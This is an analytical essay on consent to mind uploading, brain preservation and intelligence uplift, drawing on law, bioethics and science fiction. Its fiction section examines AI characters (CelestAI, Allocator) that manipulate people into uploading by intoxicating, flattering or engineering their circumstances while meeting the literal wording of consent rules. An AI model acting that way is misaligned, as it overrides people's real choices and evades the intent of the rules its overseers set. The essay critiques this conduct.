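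This case shows how badly people can predict their own reactions, even with good information. It doesn't show that the surgeons lacked permission, and the patient doesn't claim they did. If people could consent only to what they could imagine, nobody could validly agree to a first pregnancy, or to an implant that let them hear for the first time. Doctors would have to refuse such treatments to people who want them, supposedly out of respect for their autonomy. The company owes Irene a plain warning that neither of them knows what the life would be like or how it would change her. If she then decides to find out, her consent can be valid even if her prediction is poor.

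### A mind that remembers agreeing

Suppose the company uploads Irene, who had agreed to let it run tests on the upload for a year. On the third day, the upload says that it remembers agreeing to the tests but hates them and wants them to stop.

If the upload is Irene, she is withdrawing her consent, as a volunteer in any medical study may. If it is somebody new, it never consented but only remembers doing so, and a man who falsely remembers signing a lease doesn't owe the rent. So if the upload is conscious, the company has to stop the tests in either case. If the company can't tell whether it is conscious, stopping is much safer, because stopping by mistake would lose only some data.

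One of Hayworth's own examples supports this. A researcher tells a volunteer, John, that he will make an exact copy of him and then stick a pin in one of the two Johns. Beforehand, John says it makes no difference which one. After the copying, the John whom the researcher picks is afraid and the other is visibly relieved. Hayworth concludes that people are illogical about the self. But even if he is right, it would be strange for the researcher to force the pin on a protesting John because he hadn't minded earlier. Each John can now be hurt separately, so each needs to be able to refuse.

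The same reasoning applies if Irene paid for the procedure by promising that the upload would work for the company for ten years. If the upload is a new person, it isn't a party to the contract. If it is Irene and she refuses to work, she may owe the company money, but English and American courts generally don't force people to carry out contracts for personal service.

Nobody can ask an upload whether it wants to exist before switching it on. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, proposes that a guardian, such as a research review board, could consent on the new mind's behalf and set conditions. It also suggests putting a mind to sleep promptly if tests show a serious problem. A guardian who reported to the company creating the upload would be of little use, for the same reasons that a wife guaranteeing her husband's debts needs her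 own solicitor. The guardian's authority should end once the upload can make its own decisions.

### Further copies, edits and running speed

Consent is usually narrow, so Irene's agreement to be uploaded once doesn't cover a second upload or changes to an upload's memory or personality. Uploading differs most from surgery on these points, because surgery can't create a second patient.

The forum post *3. Uploading* proposes that each uploaded person should keep one vote and one set of human rights, divided among the original and all the copies. This would stop people from winning elections by duplicating themselves. Dividing the right to refuse makes much less sense, because each copy needs a whole right over its own mind. If Irene has four copies and one of them objects to an edit of its mind, the consent of the other three doesn't make the edit acceptable to that copy.

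An edit to an upload could make the upload approve of the edit, so the company should describe the change beforehand, get the unedited upload's agreement and keep a way to reverse the change.

A person who consents to being uploaded can easily overlook how fast the upload might run. Schneider and Mandik write in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future* that neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second, roughly seven orders of magnitude slower than microprocessors. An upload couldn't necessarily run ten million times faster than a brain, because a processor would need many steps to imitate billions of neurons working at once. But even a much smaller increase would change what Irene had agreed to. At 1,000 times normal speed, an upload would live through about 2.7 years in a day, and 1,000 years in a year of tests. If it asked for the tests to stop and a technician read the message eight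 hours later, it would have waited about 11 months.

Irene's form should therefore give every duration as the upload would experience it, set a maximum speed for running the upload, and specify how quickly somebody must answer a request to stop.

### Who can withdraw

Irene can withdraw at any time before the surgeons start. After a destructive scan, her brain no longer exists, and the upload can only ask the company to pause, slow down or delete it. The company should grant a pause immediately because it can be reversed. Deletion is permanent, so it makes sense to wait and ask again, as a doctor would before acting on a sudden request to die.

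If the scan was non-destructive, Irene might change her mind about the upload while the upload wants to carry on. Before anyone runs the scan, it is information about her, and she should be able to have it erased. Once a conscious upload is running, erasing it might kill someone. Similarly, British fertility law lets a person withdraw consent to the use of an embryo made from their eggs or sperm, but only until a clinic has transferred it to a woman's womb.

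Control of a stored scan is harder to assign when the original is dead and several copies are running. Each running copy has a reason to object to a new one, because the new copy would have all their private memories. The most cautious rule would forbid new copies unless Irene had explicitly permitted them and every running copy agreed.

The right to withdraw also depends on having an alternative. A BMJ blog post describes a trial of brain implants for depression in which 44 patients wanted to keep their devices when the trial ended. They had to pay for maintenance and any further surgery themselves, so they risked losing the implants. An upload would depend on its provider to keep existing. If the company could switch it off for non-payment, its agreement to new terms, such as longer hours or a change of personality, would be no freer than agreement at gunpoint. Before she signs, Irene needs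 to know who will pay for the computers, what happens if the company goes bankrupt, and whether the upload could move to another provider.

### Consent to brain preservation

Some people are already making decisions of this kind. Cryonics companies such as Alcor, in the US, store people's heads or bodies at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that they can one day be revived. Chalmers notes that nobody knows whether this preserves enough information to reconstruct the person. Even Hayworth, who set up a prize to encourage better methods, calls Alcor "a small, highly-suspect company" in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, and distinguishes its service from what research might make possible. A company would be misleading its customers if it described what research might make possible and let them assume they were buying it.

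Because preservation normally follows death, a customer for whom it fails has lost money and an ordinary burial. The stakes would be far higher if preservation came first. In 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported that Nectome, an American start-up, planned to preserve the brains of terminally ill people while they were still alive, using a method its founders called "100 percent fatal". Nectome had already taken deposits. Those customers would face Irene's choice without knowing whether anyone would ever run the upload.

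People who agree to preservation may also disagree about what they are agreeing to. Anissimov, reporting on a colloquium about the law of preserved people, writes that they "(obviously) consent to be revived", but revival could mean several things. Chalmers distinguishes between restarting the preserved brain, which he compares to waking from a long coma, and scanning it and running an upload. He also imagines technicians making a series of uploads with better and better scanners before anyone restarts the brain. A woman who hoped doctors would repair her body hasn't clearly agreed to wake up as software, and it is even less clear that she has agreed to be one of the early uploads.

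Terasem, a movement founded by the American entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, works from records instead of brains. Its members store "mindfiles", collections of personal information from which future software, or "mindware", might rebuild a mind. Its *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025) was still examining how far this project had progressed. In a Terasem journal, Rothblatt (2008) applies the usual principles of medical ethics to reviving people this way. She says it is very important to get informed consent from everyone who is to be revived. She also argues that once reliable mindware exists, fairness requires using it for every patient who has deposited a mindfile.

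These two demands conflict if some people deposit records for other reasons. A man who stored his diaries and videos for his grandchildren has not asked anyone to build a conscious being from them, and fairness to other depositors doesn't make up for his lack of consent. The risk of rebuilding someone without consent is greater with records than with preserved brains because so many people hold records. A family or a company could try to rebuild someone who had never heard of uploading.

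Rothblatt's consent requirement is therefore a good start, but a preserved person can't answer questions or withdraw, perhaps for a century. Anyone signing up today should be able to accept or refuse each possibility separately, including restarting the brain, uploading it, experimental runs, further copies and edits. They could also name a person or organization to interpret their wishes, with power to stop a revival that is going badly but not to permit anything they had refused. If they left a question blank, the people holding the brain or the records should treat the answer as no, because they can keep waiting, but once they wake a mind it is already living with their decision.

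## Consent to having one's intelligence raised

Irene could at least read and follow the consent form for uploading, even though it left open whether she would survive. But uplift, which means raising the intelligence of a human or an animal well above its present level, might have some consequences that are too complicated for anyone to understand without undergoing it first, much as a four-year-old can't follow an explanation of a mortgage.

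Nobody yet knows how to raise a person's intelligence, and the nearest attempts are modest. Roche tested a drug called basmisanil, hoping it would improve thinking in people with Down's syndrome, but it did no better than a placebo. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* mentions mice that reportedly learned several tasks better after scientists gave them human glial progenitor cells, which develop into the brain's support cells.

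Suppose a clinic could raise intelligence much further. It wants to treat Dana, a competent adult; Leo, a thirty-year-old man with an intellectual disability; and Kito, a healthy chimpanzee.

### A competent adult

The philosopher Nicholas Agar advises people like Dana to refuse. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013), he accepts moderate improvements but rejects radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond what is now humanly possible. He argues that much of what people value depends on having roughly human abilities. Dana, for example, loves playing chess with her father. If she could see thirty moves ahead, their games might interest her no more than noughts and crosses does now. She would gain other pleasures, but at present she has little reason to care about them as she does about the chess.

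Agar also doubts that Dana can settle the matter by asking people who have already had the treatment. They may rationally prefer their new lives while she rationally prefers her current one, because the treatment has changed the standards by which they judge.

In a 2008 essay, *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Nick Bostrom argues that a life with far greater abilities could be very good for someone who grew into it, as adulthood can be for a child who grows up. Few adults regret no longer enjoying peekaboo. The bioethicist John Harris sees enhancement as continuous with what people already do to improve themselves. A 2008 review of his book in The New Atlantis compares him to a policeman who stands in front of the bodies and tells bystanders there is nothing to see.

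Even if Agar is right, he has given Dana a reason to refuse but hasn't shown that she can't consent. She can read his books, accept that she may lose interest in chess, and go ahead. She can't know what her new life would be like, but that is the problem of transformative experience, which a plain warning can be enough to deal with.

It is harder for the clinic to warn Dana about an effect she can't grasp. Suppose its uplifted staff have discovered that patients lose something they used to care about, but the staff can't describe the loss in terms an ordinary person would follow. They can still tell her that the effect exists, and how many patients say they would have refused if they had understood it. If most would have refused and the clinic keeps quiet, it controls her decision in the way Bromwich and Millum describe.

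*Beyond human limits* recommends counselling for people considering enhancement, and restricting certain kinds to people who fully understand the risks. But it also says people may be unable to fully understand the long-term consequences, especially of moral and cognitive enhancement. If both points are right, no unenhanced person could qualify for Dana's treatment. It would be more reasonable to require her to understand what the clinic can explain, and to know roughly how much it can't explain.

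Dana's freedom to refuse also depends on what she would lose by refusing. In *Import AI 427*, Clark summarises an essay about a future in which people can merge with machines, upload themselves, or stay on Earth unaugmented, and live in great abundance whichever they choose. Dana would lose less by refusing in that world than in one where nobody employed unenhanced people, but she might still lose a great deal if her children chose to leave.

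### Someone who can agree but may not be able to decide

Leo works in a garden, hates needles and wants to be able to take the bus alone. A nurse tells him the treatment would make him much cleverer, and he says yes. He has some idea of what this means, because he thinks of his sister as clever. But if he can't weigh the possibility of growing apart from his friends, he may lack the capacity to make this decision, although he has the capacity for many others.

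Leo's yes is then assent, which is agreement from someone who can't give valid consent. *Interdisciplinary Animal Research Ethics* traces the idea to discussions of children in medical ethics. American rules on research with children require affirmative agreement, so merely failing to object doesn't count as assent. Assent doesn't waive Leo's right against the treatment, so somebody else must have the authority to approve it. But his assent matters, because forcing an optional treatment on a man who resists it is worse than giving it to one who cooperates.

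The person deciding for Leo could use substituted judgement, which means choosing what he would choose if he had capacity. This works best for people who once had capacity, such as a lawyer with dementia whose family remember her views. Leo has never had the capacity to make a decision like this one.

In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the highest court in Massachusetts applied substituted judgement to a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a mental age of under three. The court asked what he would decide if he were competent but took his present and future incompetence into account. Such a chooser would know that chemotherapy would make the patient suffer without understanding why, and the court approved the decision to withhold it. This test gives little guidance about Leo, because his treatment would remove the incompetence that the chooser has to take into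 account.

In *Matter of Storar* (1981), New York's Court of Appeals refused to speculate in this way about another man with a profound intellectual disability. It cited an expert who had compared such speculation to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?"

English law instead requires the decision to be in Leo's best interests. The decision-maker must consider his wishes, feelings, beliefs and values as well as any medical benefit. They must also help him take part as far as he can and, where practicable, consult the people who care for him. That makes a modest treatment easier to justify than a radical one. A small improvement might let him take the bus alone, which he already wants to do. Turning him into a brilliant physicist would serve none of his present aims and could end his pleasure in the garden. His fear of needles counts too, and there seems to be little reason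 to override it for a treatment he doesn't need.

### Uplifting animals

Pepper and Healey, in *Interspecies Justice*, argue that competence depends on the decision, so a dog can be competent to choose between a walk and a rest in the shade. But they don't think the dog can consent to the walk, because it would have to know that it has rights and can waive them, and intend to give permission. It can still assent, by willingly going along with something it understands, or dissent, for example by struggling or hiding. They require stronger evidence of assent when more is at stake.

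Kito might hold out her arm for an injection because she expects a grape. If she has had injections before, she has assented to this one, but she has not assented to uplift, because she has no idea what it is.

*Towards An Agency Turn in Animal Law* describes a research model that requires both ongoing assent from the animal and informed consent from a human representative. *What Would Miffy Do?* proposes applying informed consent by proxy to all sentient animals. Under the first model, Kito could end her part in most experiments by walking away. Walking away after an uplifting injection would change nothing, so the decision would rest almost entirely with the representative.

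Dvorsky (2021), in *All Together Now*, argues that humans would be obliged to uplift apes, dolphins and elephants, and could assume that they agreed. He adapts the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that fair principles are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society:

1. The veil should also hide each chooser's species.
2. The choosers would try to make the worst possible outcome as good as they could.
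3. Being born an ape, an elephant or a dolphin while humans run a highly advanced society counts as a worst outcome.
4. The choosers would therefore want humans to uplift these animals once the technology existed.
5. So humanity can assume that it has their consent.

Other writers defend a duty to enhance animals on different grounds. Chan, in *Should we enhance animals?*, argues that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, so can enhancing animals. Someone who denies any duty to enhance humans can accept this and still leave Kito alone. Magaña and Paez argue for a duty, which other considerations could outweigh, to give animals the abilities they need for democratic politics. They point out that animals can't hold their human representatives accountable. This is a serious problem for all proxy consent, including any given to Kito's uplift.

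Futurismic's *Uplift ethics, round two*, a blog post replying to Dvorsky, presents him with a dilemma. If apes are persons, they have a right not to undergo major changes without their express consent. If they are not, uplifters are assuming that the human way of being is superior. The post adds that the apes would receive any benefit but would also bear all the risk.

The first half of this dilemma overlooks that a toddler is a person and her parents may still have her vaccinated. But the vaccine protects the toddler from a disease, while Kito is healthy and needs treatment only if being a chimpanzee is itself a misfortune. Dvorsky comes close to saying it is when he suggests that great apes can be seen as disabled humans. Futurismic replies that apes may be perfectly happy in the environment they evolved in.

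Rules against cruelty would not settle this disagreement. Chan and Harris (2011) note in *Does a Fish Need a Bicycle?* that concern for the welfare of research animals has focused mainly on harm and suffering. Rules that covered only pain might allow a painless uplift that left Kito bored by every other chimpanzee.

### What the being would have agreed to

Dvorsky relies on hypothetical consent, which is what a being would agree to if it were able. Surgeons operate on an unconscious man partly because he would presumably agree if he were awake. The imagined man has the same values as the real one and differs only in being awake. But anyone imagining Kito deciding about uplift would have to give her language, long-term foresight and the concept of a right. The imagined Kito would already have the abilities that uplift is supposed to provide, and would probably value them.

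Dvorsky can answer that his choosers don't know their species, so they have no reason to favour clever species. But his conclusion depends on how they rank the outcomes, and being behind the veil of ignorance doesn't help them judge how good a chimpanzee's life is. If they thought the worst fate was to be a botched experiment, at home among neither apes nor humans, the same caution would lead them to forbid uplift and protect forests instead.

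Another approach is to ask what a much cleverer Kito would want for Kito as she actually is. Peter Railton's theory of a person's good takes a similar approach. The cleverer Kito might want Kito to have figs, safety and companions, and see no benefit in making her cleverer. This reduces the bias towards intelligence, but the cleverer Kito might still undervalue pleasures she had outgrown.

Even if we knew exactly what someone would have agreed to, we would not have their permission. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a woman would have sold her bicycle for £100, a stranger still can't take it and leave the money. When waiting would be dangerous, hypothetical consent helps a surgeon respect the patient's values. It can also help somebody judge what would be good for Leo, but it doesn't waive his rights. It is a much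 weaker guide for Kito, because so little of her would remain in the person we imagine choosing.

### The comparison with children

In Reason's *Humanizing Animals*, Ronald Bailey asks why uplift should need prior consent when no human consents to the intelligence they are born with. But Kito already has an established life that uplift would interrupt, unlike a human who has not yet been born.

Education is a closer comparison, because adults spend years changing how children think without getting their consent. Doctors also put babies with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, on a special diet to prevent severe intellectual disability, and this is widely accepted even though the babies can't consent.

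However, a child will grow up whatever her parents do, and without an education she may depend on other people all her life. Leo and Kito could carry on much as they are. Teachers have also learned to read themselves, so they know what it is like, whereas the first people to offer radical uplift would be guessing what it is like to have it. And education is slow enough for a child to influence it. A six-year-old who hates the violin can usually make lessons so miserable that her parents give up, but Kito could not resist a change that happened overnight.

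Parents have authority over a child's education because somebody has to bring the child up, but nobody has that kind of authority over a wild chimpanzee. For Leo, the comparison with education works best for modest help, which resembles the classes he might take anyway.

The history of education also gives reasons for caution. Dvorsky treats the European colonisation of the Americas as an example of "cultural uplift", but acknowledges that it was traumatic and that Europeans forced some indigenous people into English schools. Futurismic points out that colonisers also described such projects as compassionate. Their confidence that the change would help therefore did not prevent harm, even though they were dealing with other humans, whom they could have asked.

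### One stage at a time

Leo would benefit most from having his intelligence raised in small steps, with a fresh decision before each. His representative could approve a slight, reversible improvement that served his existing aims. After a few such steps, Leo might have the capacity to decide for himself whether to continue, stop or go back. Others should make only the decisions needed to get him to that point.

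Kito would need many more steps before she could understand the idea of permission, but her moral status might rise sooner. *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras* argues that if an animal with human brain cells developed every capacity sufficient for full moral status, experimenting on it without its consent would be morally equivalent to experimenting on a human without consent. A laboratory could therefore begin a project under the rules for animals and later need its subject's permission to continue. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* mentions a proposed mirror task to test for self-awareness, but an animal could recognise itself in a mirror without knowing that it could refuse an injection. Velcro City's *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris* quotes Professor Baldwin, a philosopher at York, who recommended holding off if modified monkeys began to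 acquire abilities similar to those of chimpanzees.

Dvorsky suggests uplifting several animals first and asking them whether the change was desirable. Reason raises the possibility that they would rather go back. Their answers would be useful evidence, subject to the usual doubts about approval after the fact. But the uplifted animals could not give permission for other apes, and nobody would have had permission to uplift the first few.

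Futurismic is more sympathetic to leaving brain-boosting headsets where apes could find them and experiment. If Kito put one on, it would at first be out of curiosity. By the tenth time, she would know something of what it did, and she could still take it off. This is closer to an informed choice than the other options, as long as she doesn't keep coming back to the headset only because it gives her pleasure.

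Dana could validly consent to each increase in her intelligence and still end up at a level she would have refused at the start. Suppose there are ten levels of intelligence above her present one. At each level, she thinks the ideal would be two levels higher, and she likes other levels less the further they are from that ideal. At level 0, she would be glad to move to level 1, 2 or 3, indifferent between level 4 and staying put, and opposed to level 5 or above. She agrees to level 1. Her ideal is now level 3, so she agrees to level 2. She continues in this way, wanting each step, until she reaches level 10, although she would have refused to go straight there from level 0.

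All ten consents can be valid, because each permits only the next step and none has to involve deception. In ordinary life, too, a woman who would have been horrified at eighteen by the thought of becoming a tax lawyer may become one through a series of jobs, and her view at eighteen doesn't bind her later choices.

Dana's consent to the first step is more doubtful if the clinic knows where that step usually leads. If nine in ten patients who reach level 1 go on to level 10, she would want to know that before she starts. She might then refuse level 1, as a former smoker refuses a single cigarette. If the clinic hides the figure because it expects her to refuse, her consent even to level 1 may be invalid.

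The reason her ideal keeps moving also matters. At level 3 she might see something worthwhile that she had missed before, and so have a good reason to continue. But if the treatment makes people crave the next treatment, the clinic is producing the wishes it relies on. The clinic could check for this by making patients wait several months between stages, since a craving might fade, and by letting them return to a lower level.

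Dana could also set a limit in advance, such as level 3. The case for enforcing it is weaker than it was for Clara's advance refusal, which protected her from a highly persuasive AI system, because Dana's limit would restrain a later self who might understand the choice better than she does now. A more flexible limit could allow level 4 only after she has spent a year at level 3 and then talked to an unenhanced friend who knew her before the first treatment. The friend might not follow all her reasons for continuing, but could remind her what she had wanted to keep.

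## Agreements of this kind in fiction

Nobody has yet uploaded a person or made anyone vastly more intelligent, so the fullest accounts of people agreeing to such offers are in fiction. A writer can follow a character from the first conversation to consequences thousands of years later, and can decide facts that Irene could never find out, such as whether an upload is conscious. Because these facts are invented, a story can't show that uploading would work, or how easily an AI system could persuade people to do it. But it can show how a clever character might get around a rule about consent, and readers can find out whether they still accept a principle after spending time with someone who has to live with the result.

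### Getting the right words

*Friendship is Optimal* (2012) is fan fiction about the cartoon *My Little Pony*, by an author who uses the name Iceman. A games company builds an AI, CelestAI, to run an online world of talking ponies. Her only aim is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. She can do this far better if people live in the game permanently, so she invents a form of mind uploading that destroys the body. Hanna, who runs the company, has programmed her not to upload or alter anyone without their spoken or written consent, and not to coerce anyone.

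Lars, who works for the company, despises the ponies and supports uploading only because it will make him rich. CelestAI gets him to a centre where customers can visit the game without uploading. There he gets drunk on a single virtual beer and, while drunk, agrees to upload. TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, a fan-written guide, takes his drunkenness as a hint that CelestAI has put a large dose of alcohol into his blood.

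If Lars was too drunk to weigh the decision, CelestAI had made sure he lacked the capacity to make it. She still kept to her rule, because Hanna defined consent as certain words without specifying what the speaker had to know or what condition he had to be in. Bolinger also thinks that words can be enough, but she makes an exception for words that the listener has reason to doubt, and Hanna's rule does not.

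Lars hates his first month as a pony called Hoppy Times. He learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed being a pony, and that he would have refused if she had offered this at the start. He asks why she didn't lead him to want the change. She stares at him, and he realises that she has. She makes the change at his request, and he settles into a life of drink and sex.

This second agreement is better than the first, because Lars knows what the change will do, has learned from experience why he might want it, and has worked out that CelestAI planned for him to ask. But his misery came from an upload he had not validly agreed to, and she kept quiet about the remedy until he was desperate for one. If a surgeon operates on a man without permission and the man later asks for painkillers, his consent to the painkillers doesn't excuse the operation. Painkillers would also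 leave him free to go on resenting the surgeon, whereas CelestAI's change takes away most of what Lars had to complain about. She produced his later contentment, so it is weak evidence that she treated him well.

CelestAI persuades David, a lonely student, to upload his mind partly by telling him that most attractive women at college chase a minority of "alpha bad boys", which explains his failures in a way that flatters him. Iceman never establishes whether this is true, and CelestAI would presumably have told David something else if that had worked better. She has also designed a pony, Butterscotch, for him to fall in love with. When he uploads, CelestAI gives Butterscotch a full mind and edits parts of her past, and nobody asks Butterscotch whether she wants either change.

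CelestAI can also influence people by changing their circumstances. As more people upload, including those who do essential jobs, life gets harder for everyone who stays. When Lars objects that arranging this is coercion, she answers that it doesn't meet the definition in her program. Defoloce's fan sequel *Always Say No*, as TV Tropes summarises it, takes place after most people have uploaded and civilisation has nearly collapsed. Somebody who uploads at that point may sincerely prefer it to staying. But like the woman in Enoch's example who agrees to become a third wife, they have chosen between two options without consenting to having only those two.

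### Readers who would say yes

By the end of Iceman's story, almost everyone has uploaded, and the last man on Earth has died without agreeing. CelestAI then begins turning the rest of the universe into computers, including any aliens who don't fit her definition of a human. In *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon, Gwern reports that about half of readers see a utopia and the other half a particularly horrifying dystopia. One reaction he considers typical is that life under CelestAI would be hell but still better than the present world.

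Some readers of *Friendship is Optimal* are more enthusiastic. Irpan (2023), in *EFNW 2023*, describes a chatbot project that began when a fan decided they wanted CelestAI in their life, though he doubts that this is the right reaction to the story. According to TV Tropes, some readers had to be told that Iceman meant it as cosmic horror. One passage of *Varieties of Doom* uses CelestAI to describe a hollow existence in which everything a person interacts with might be her in disguise. A post on the Eldraeverse forum, also called *Friendship is Optimal*, takes a middle position. It says that humanity was absurdly lucky to survive in recognisable form, given how badly people who experiment with such machines could expect to fare, but the poster would still prefer "rather tighter consent rules".

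These readers are partly answering different questions. Those who see a utopia are mostly judging how well life turns out for the people who upload, and they have a strong case if they compare it with illness and death. But Lars can be better off than he was on Earth and still not have given permission. The case for a utopia also depends on facts that Iceman supplies. In the story, uploaded people survive and CelestAI really does satisfy their values, so nobody has Hugo's problem of signing up confidently for what may be his death. A real person who heard the same promises from CelestAI could not check them.

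Iceman also decides that the persuasion works. Readers never see an argument that would persuade almost anyone, because a human author can't write one. In the discussion of Chatoyance's spin-off *Caelum Est Conterrens*, a commenter who appears to be Iceman concedes that CelestAI should have spoken differently to each character and didn't. Iceman's story shows what someone with CelestAI's abilities could do under Hanna's rules, but it is no evidence that an AI system could have those abilities. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), Iceman remains proud of the story but rejects one common argument for expecting trained AI systems to acquire goals of their own.

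### Overruling a spoken no

CelestAI cannot act without the right words, whatever the person feels. The aliens in Octavia Butler's novel *Dawn* (1987) instead trust what they think a person feels over what the person says.

In Octavia Butler's novel *Dawn*, Lilith Iyapo wakes on a spaceship about 250 years after a nuclear war. The Oankali, who travel through space trading genes with other species, have rescued the survivors and are making the Earth habitable again. In return they intend to interbreed with humans, and they have ensured that no human can have a child without them. They reveal this to Lilith gradually. She understands the terms once she hears them but has no acceptable way to refuse.

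Nikanj belongs to a third Oankali sex, the ooloi. It can sense a person's body chemistry and give intense pleasure by linking directly to the nerves. It drugs Lilith's partner, Joseph, before doing this to him the first time. The second time, it tells him that he can choose. He refuses, but Nikanj holds on to him and says, "Your body has made a different choice."

Butler gives readers little reason to think that Nikanj has misread Joseph's body, and Joseph soon stops resisting. This makes the scene a good test of whether desire can replace consent. Most readers will probably still think that Nikanj wrongs him, which suggests that the risk of error is not the only objection to reading people's wishes from their bodies. Joseph wants the pleasure and also wants to be a man who turns it down, and consent is supposed to let him decide which of these wishes to act on. Nikanj decides for him, relying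 on a wish it helped create by giving him the experience once when he was drugged.

At the end of the novel, after another human has killed Joseph, Nikanj makes Lilith pregnant without asking her. The child is partly Joseph's and partly Oankali. When Lilith protests that the child won't be human, Nikanj answers that she is ready and rejects the pregnancy only in words. Lilith has to carry and raise the child, and Joseph can no longer say whether he wanted a daughter.

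Critics have disagreed about how much sympathy the Oankali deserve. Donna Haraway, who discusses *Dawn* in *A Cyborg Manifesto*, values Butler's fiction for breaking down the boundaries between kinds of being, but she says plainly that the Oankali coerce the survivors. A more sympathetic reader can point out that the Oankali saved the survivors' lives and believe that humans, being both intelligent and hierarchical, are bound to destroy themselves again. If they are right, waiting for permission might mean letting the species die out.

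Butler never shows that the Oankali are wrong about this. But in the sequel, *Adulthood Rites* (1988), Lilith's part-Oankali son persuades them to restore the fertility of humans who refuse the exchange and give them a colony on Mars. The Oankali still expect the colony to fail, but they give these people the right to make a choice that the Oankali think is a mistake, which neither Lilith nor Joseph had.

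### When the asker admits it

*Utopia, LOL?* (2017), a comic story by Jamie Wahls in the magazine Strange Horizons, takes the demand for explicit consent to absurd lengths. Charlie, who was frozen long ago because doctors couldn't treat his illness, wakes in a future run by an AI called Allocator. Allocator cures his cancer without asking, then invites him on a tour of simulated worlds and asks whether he consents. Charlie says "I suppose so", but Allocator isn't allowed to infer consent under its safety measures. He tries "Yeah", and Allocator tells him it needs a "Yes".

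Charlie gives Allocator his consent without knowing what it is for. Allocator has told him that he will experience a simulated reality, will be in no danger and may return whenever he likes, but not that it is about to upload him. His scatterbrained guide, Kit, mentioned that everyone now lives as an uploaded mind, but he told her that he didn't understand. She thinks the uploading is obvious, and wonders who listens to contracts any more. The tests for the word are strict, but Charlie is in much the same position as the patient who thought the doctor wanted to sketch his blood.

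Charlie chooses to live among Tolkien's elves. After ten years he is bored with perfection, and after another year as a bird he tells Kit that he wants to be useful. Allocator then asks him to pilot a probe to nearby stars. He would be alone, because Allocator's own rules prevent it from extending its influence beyond the solar system, and it puts the chance that he never returns at one in five. Kit realizes that Allocator has planned all this, including the boredom, since before it woke Charlie, and tells him so. Allocator says, "Yes, that's all true," and Charlie, looking wistful, consents.

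By the usual tests, Charlie's consent is excellent. He knows the risk and the purpose, nobody is hurrying or threatening him, and the manipulation is no longer hidden, so by Susser and colleagues' definition it is no longer manipulation. He has also learned from his boredom that he doesn't love idleness. His consent is still doubtful because Kit's warning that someone arranged his last eleven years doesn't tell him what he would want if he had spent them elsewhere, and Allocator closes the walls around him as soon as he agrees. It could have offered him a few more years in worlds that Kit had picked without its help. After he has gone, Allocator says that the voyage will make him happier than anything else would, but Wahls gives readers no other evidence for this.

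Kit's consent is harder to defend. Once Charlie has left, she notices that the hangar is nearly empty of probes. She must have guided many people to this point and then let Allocator seal off her memory of it. She is sick of memory games but agrees again because she wants to give humanity the stars. Each Kit understands what she is agreeing to and has a decent reason. But no Kit can learn from the others' decisions, and the people she guides next will have a companion who doesn't know what the tour is for. They therefore bear some of the harm from her decision.

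Earlier, Kit comes out of a game that had hidden her real life from her and tells Allocator not to let her do that again. It replies, "I won't, until the next time you ask me to." An advance refusal that Clara could cancel just by asking would not protect her.

### One person agrees and another lives with it

Allocator predicts what Kit will do by running an identical copy of her, and nobody in the story asks the copy whether she minds. In other works, characters like that copy are central to the plot.

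Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) opens with a copy of Paul Durham waking inside a computer. Durham wants to experiment on himself in simulated form, but his earlier copies all chose to end their existence soon after waking, using a command meant for that purpose. This copy tries the command and finds it no longer works. When he protests, the Durham outside insists on going ahead.

If anybody could consent for another being, it should be Durham, who shared every belief and value with his copy until the scan. The copy remembers wanting the experiment, but on waking he learns that he had agreed to own a copy and had hardly thought about being one. Durham has less excuse, because he already knows how the previous copies reacted. A researcher who locked the door because earlier volunteers had walked out could not claim that the next one was free to leave. Egan later makes it less clear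 which Durham is which, but each version in the computer has the same complaint.

Another character, Maria Deluca, is a programmer who takes work from Durham partly to pay for a scan of her dying mother, who is reluctant to have one. Durham believes that a simulated universe, once started, will continue forever without a computer to run it. Maria thinks this is nonsense and lets him include a scan of her in the launch because she expects nothing to come of it. He is right, and her copy wakes about 7,000 years later in a city full of immortals, with no way back.

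Durham told Maria what he believed, so he didn't deceive her, and she understood the words. But she agreed as an atheist might sell her soul for a few pounds, thinking there was nothing to sell. On Dougherty's 2013 account, she never intended to permit what happened. On Millum and Bromwich's account, she may have permitted the scan and even the launch. That permission does very little to justify what Durham did to the copy who wakes up, because the Maria on Earth takes his money and carries on with her life. As with Irene's upload, the copy can object whether or not she is the same person as Maria.

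In the same simulated universe, intelligent life has evolved on the planet Maria designed, and nobody consulted those beings either. The novel mostly presents their evolution as a wonder. Years later, Egan wrote on his website that he regretted treating the idea so uncritically. He had come to think that anyone who really evolved life this way would be morally bankrupt, because so many sentient creatures would have to struggle and die along the way.

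qntm's short story "Lena" (2021) takes the form of an encyclopaedia article from the future. Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, let researchers scan his brain in 2031, and the result was the first human brain image that a computer could run. Other people began copying and using the image without his permission. He tried to stop them, and American courts decided that he had no right to control it. By the time of the article, companies have run enormous numbers of copies, often as labour.

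The copies are popular with employers because Acevedo was hopeful on the day of the scan. Most other uploads wake in terror, but his wake pleased that the experiment worked and willing to help. The article recommends telling them that the year is 2033, when such research would still be new and exciting. If they are told a later date, they ask awkward questions or become alarmed. Each copy agrees to work, sincerely and often cheerfully, because employers lie to it about the date. The employers know that the truth would make it less willing, so this is close to a textbook lie about a deal-breaker. Every new copy starts from the same morning in 2031, so none can become wary through repeated deception.

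qntm never says that any of this is wrong. The article reports the copies' working life in the flat tone of a product manual, and leaves readers to be horrified by themselves. The title comes from a real case. In the early 1970s engineers cropped a *Playboy* photograph of the Swedish model Lena Forsén to test image-processing software, and researchers went on using it for decades. She had agreed to pose for the magazine, and knew nothing about the engineers. In a 2019 documentary she asked the technology industry to let her retire. Acevedo's case differs from hers in one important way, because a photograph doesn't have to live through what people do with it.

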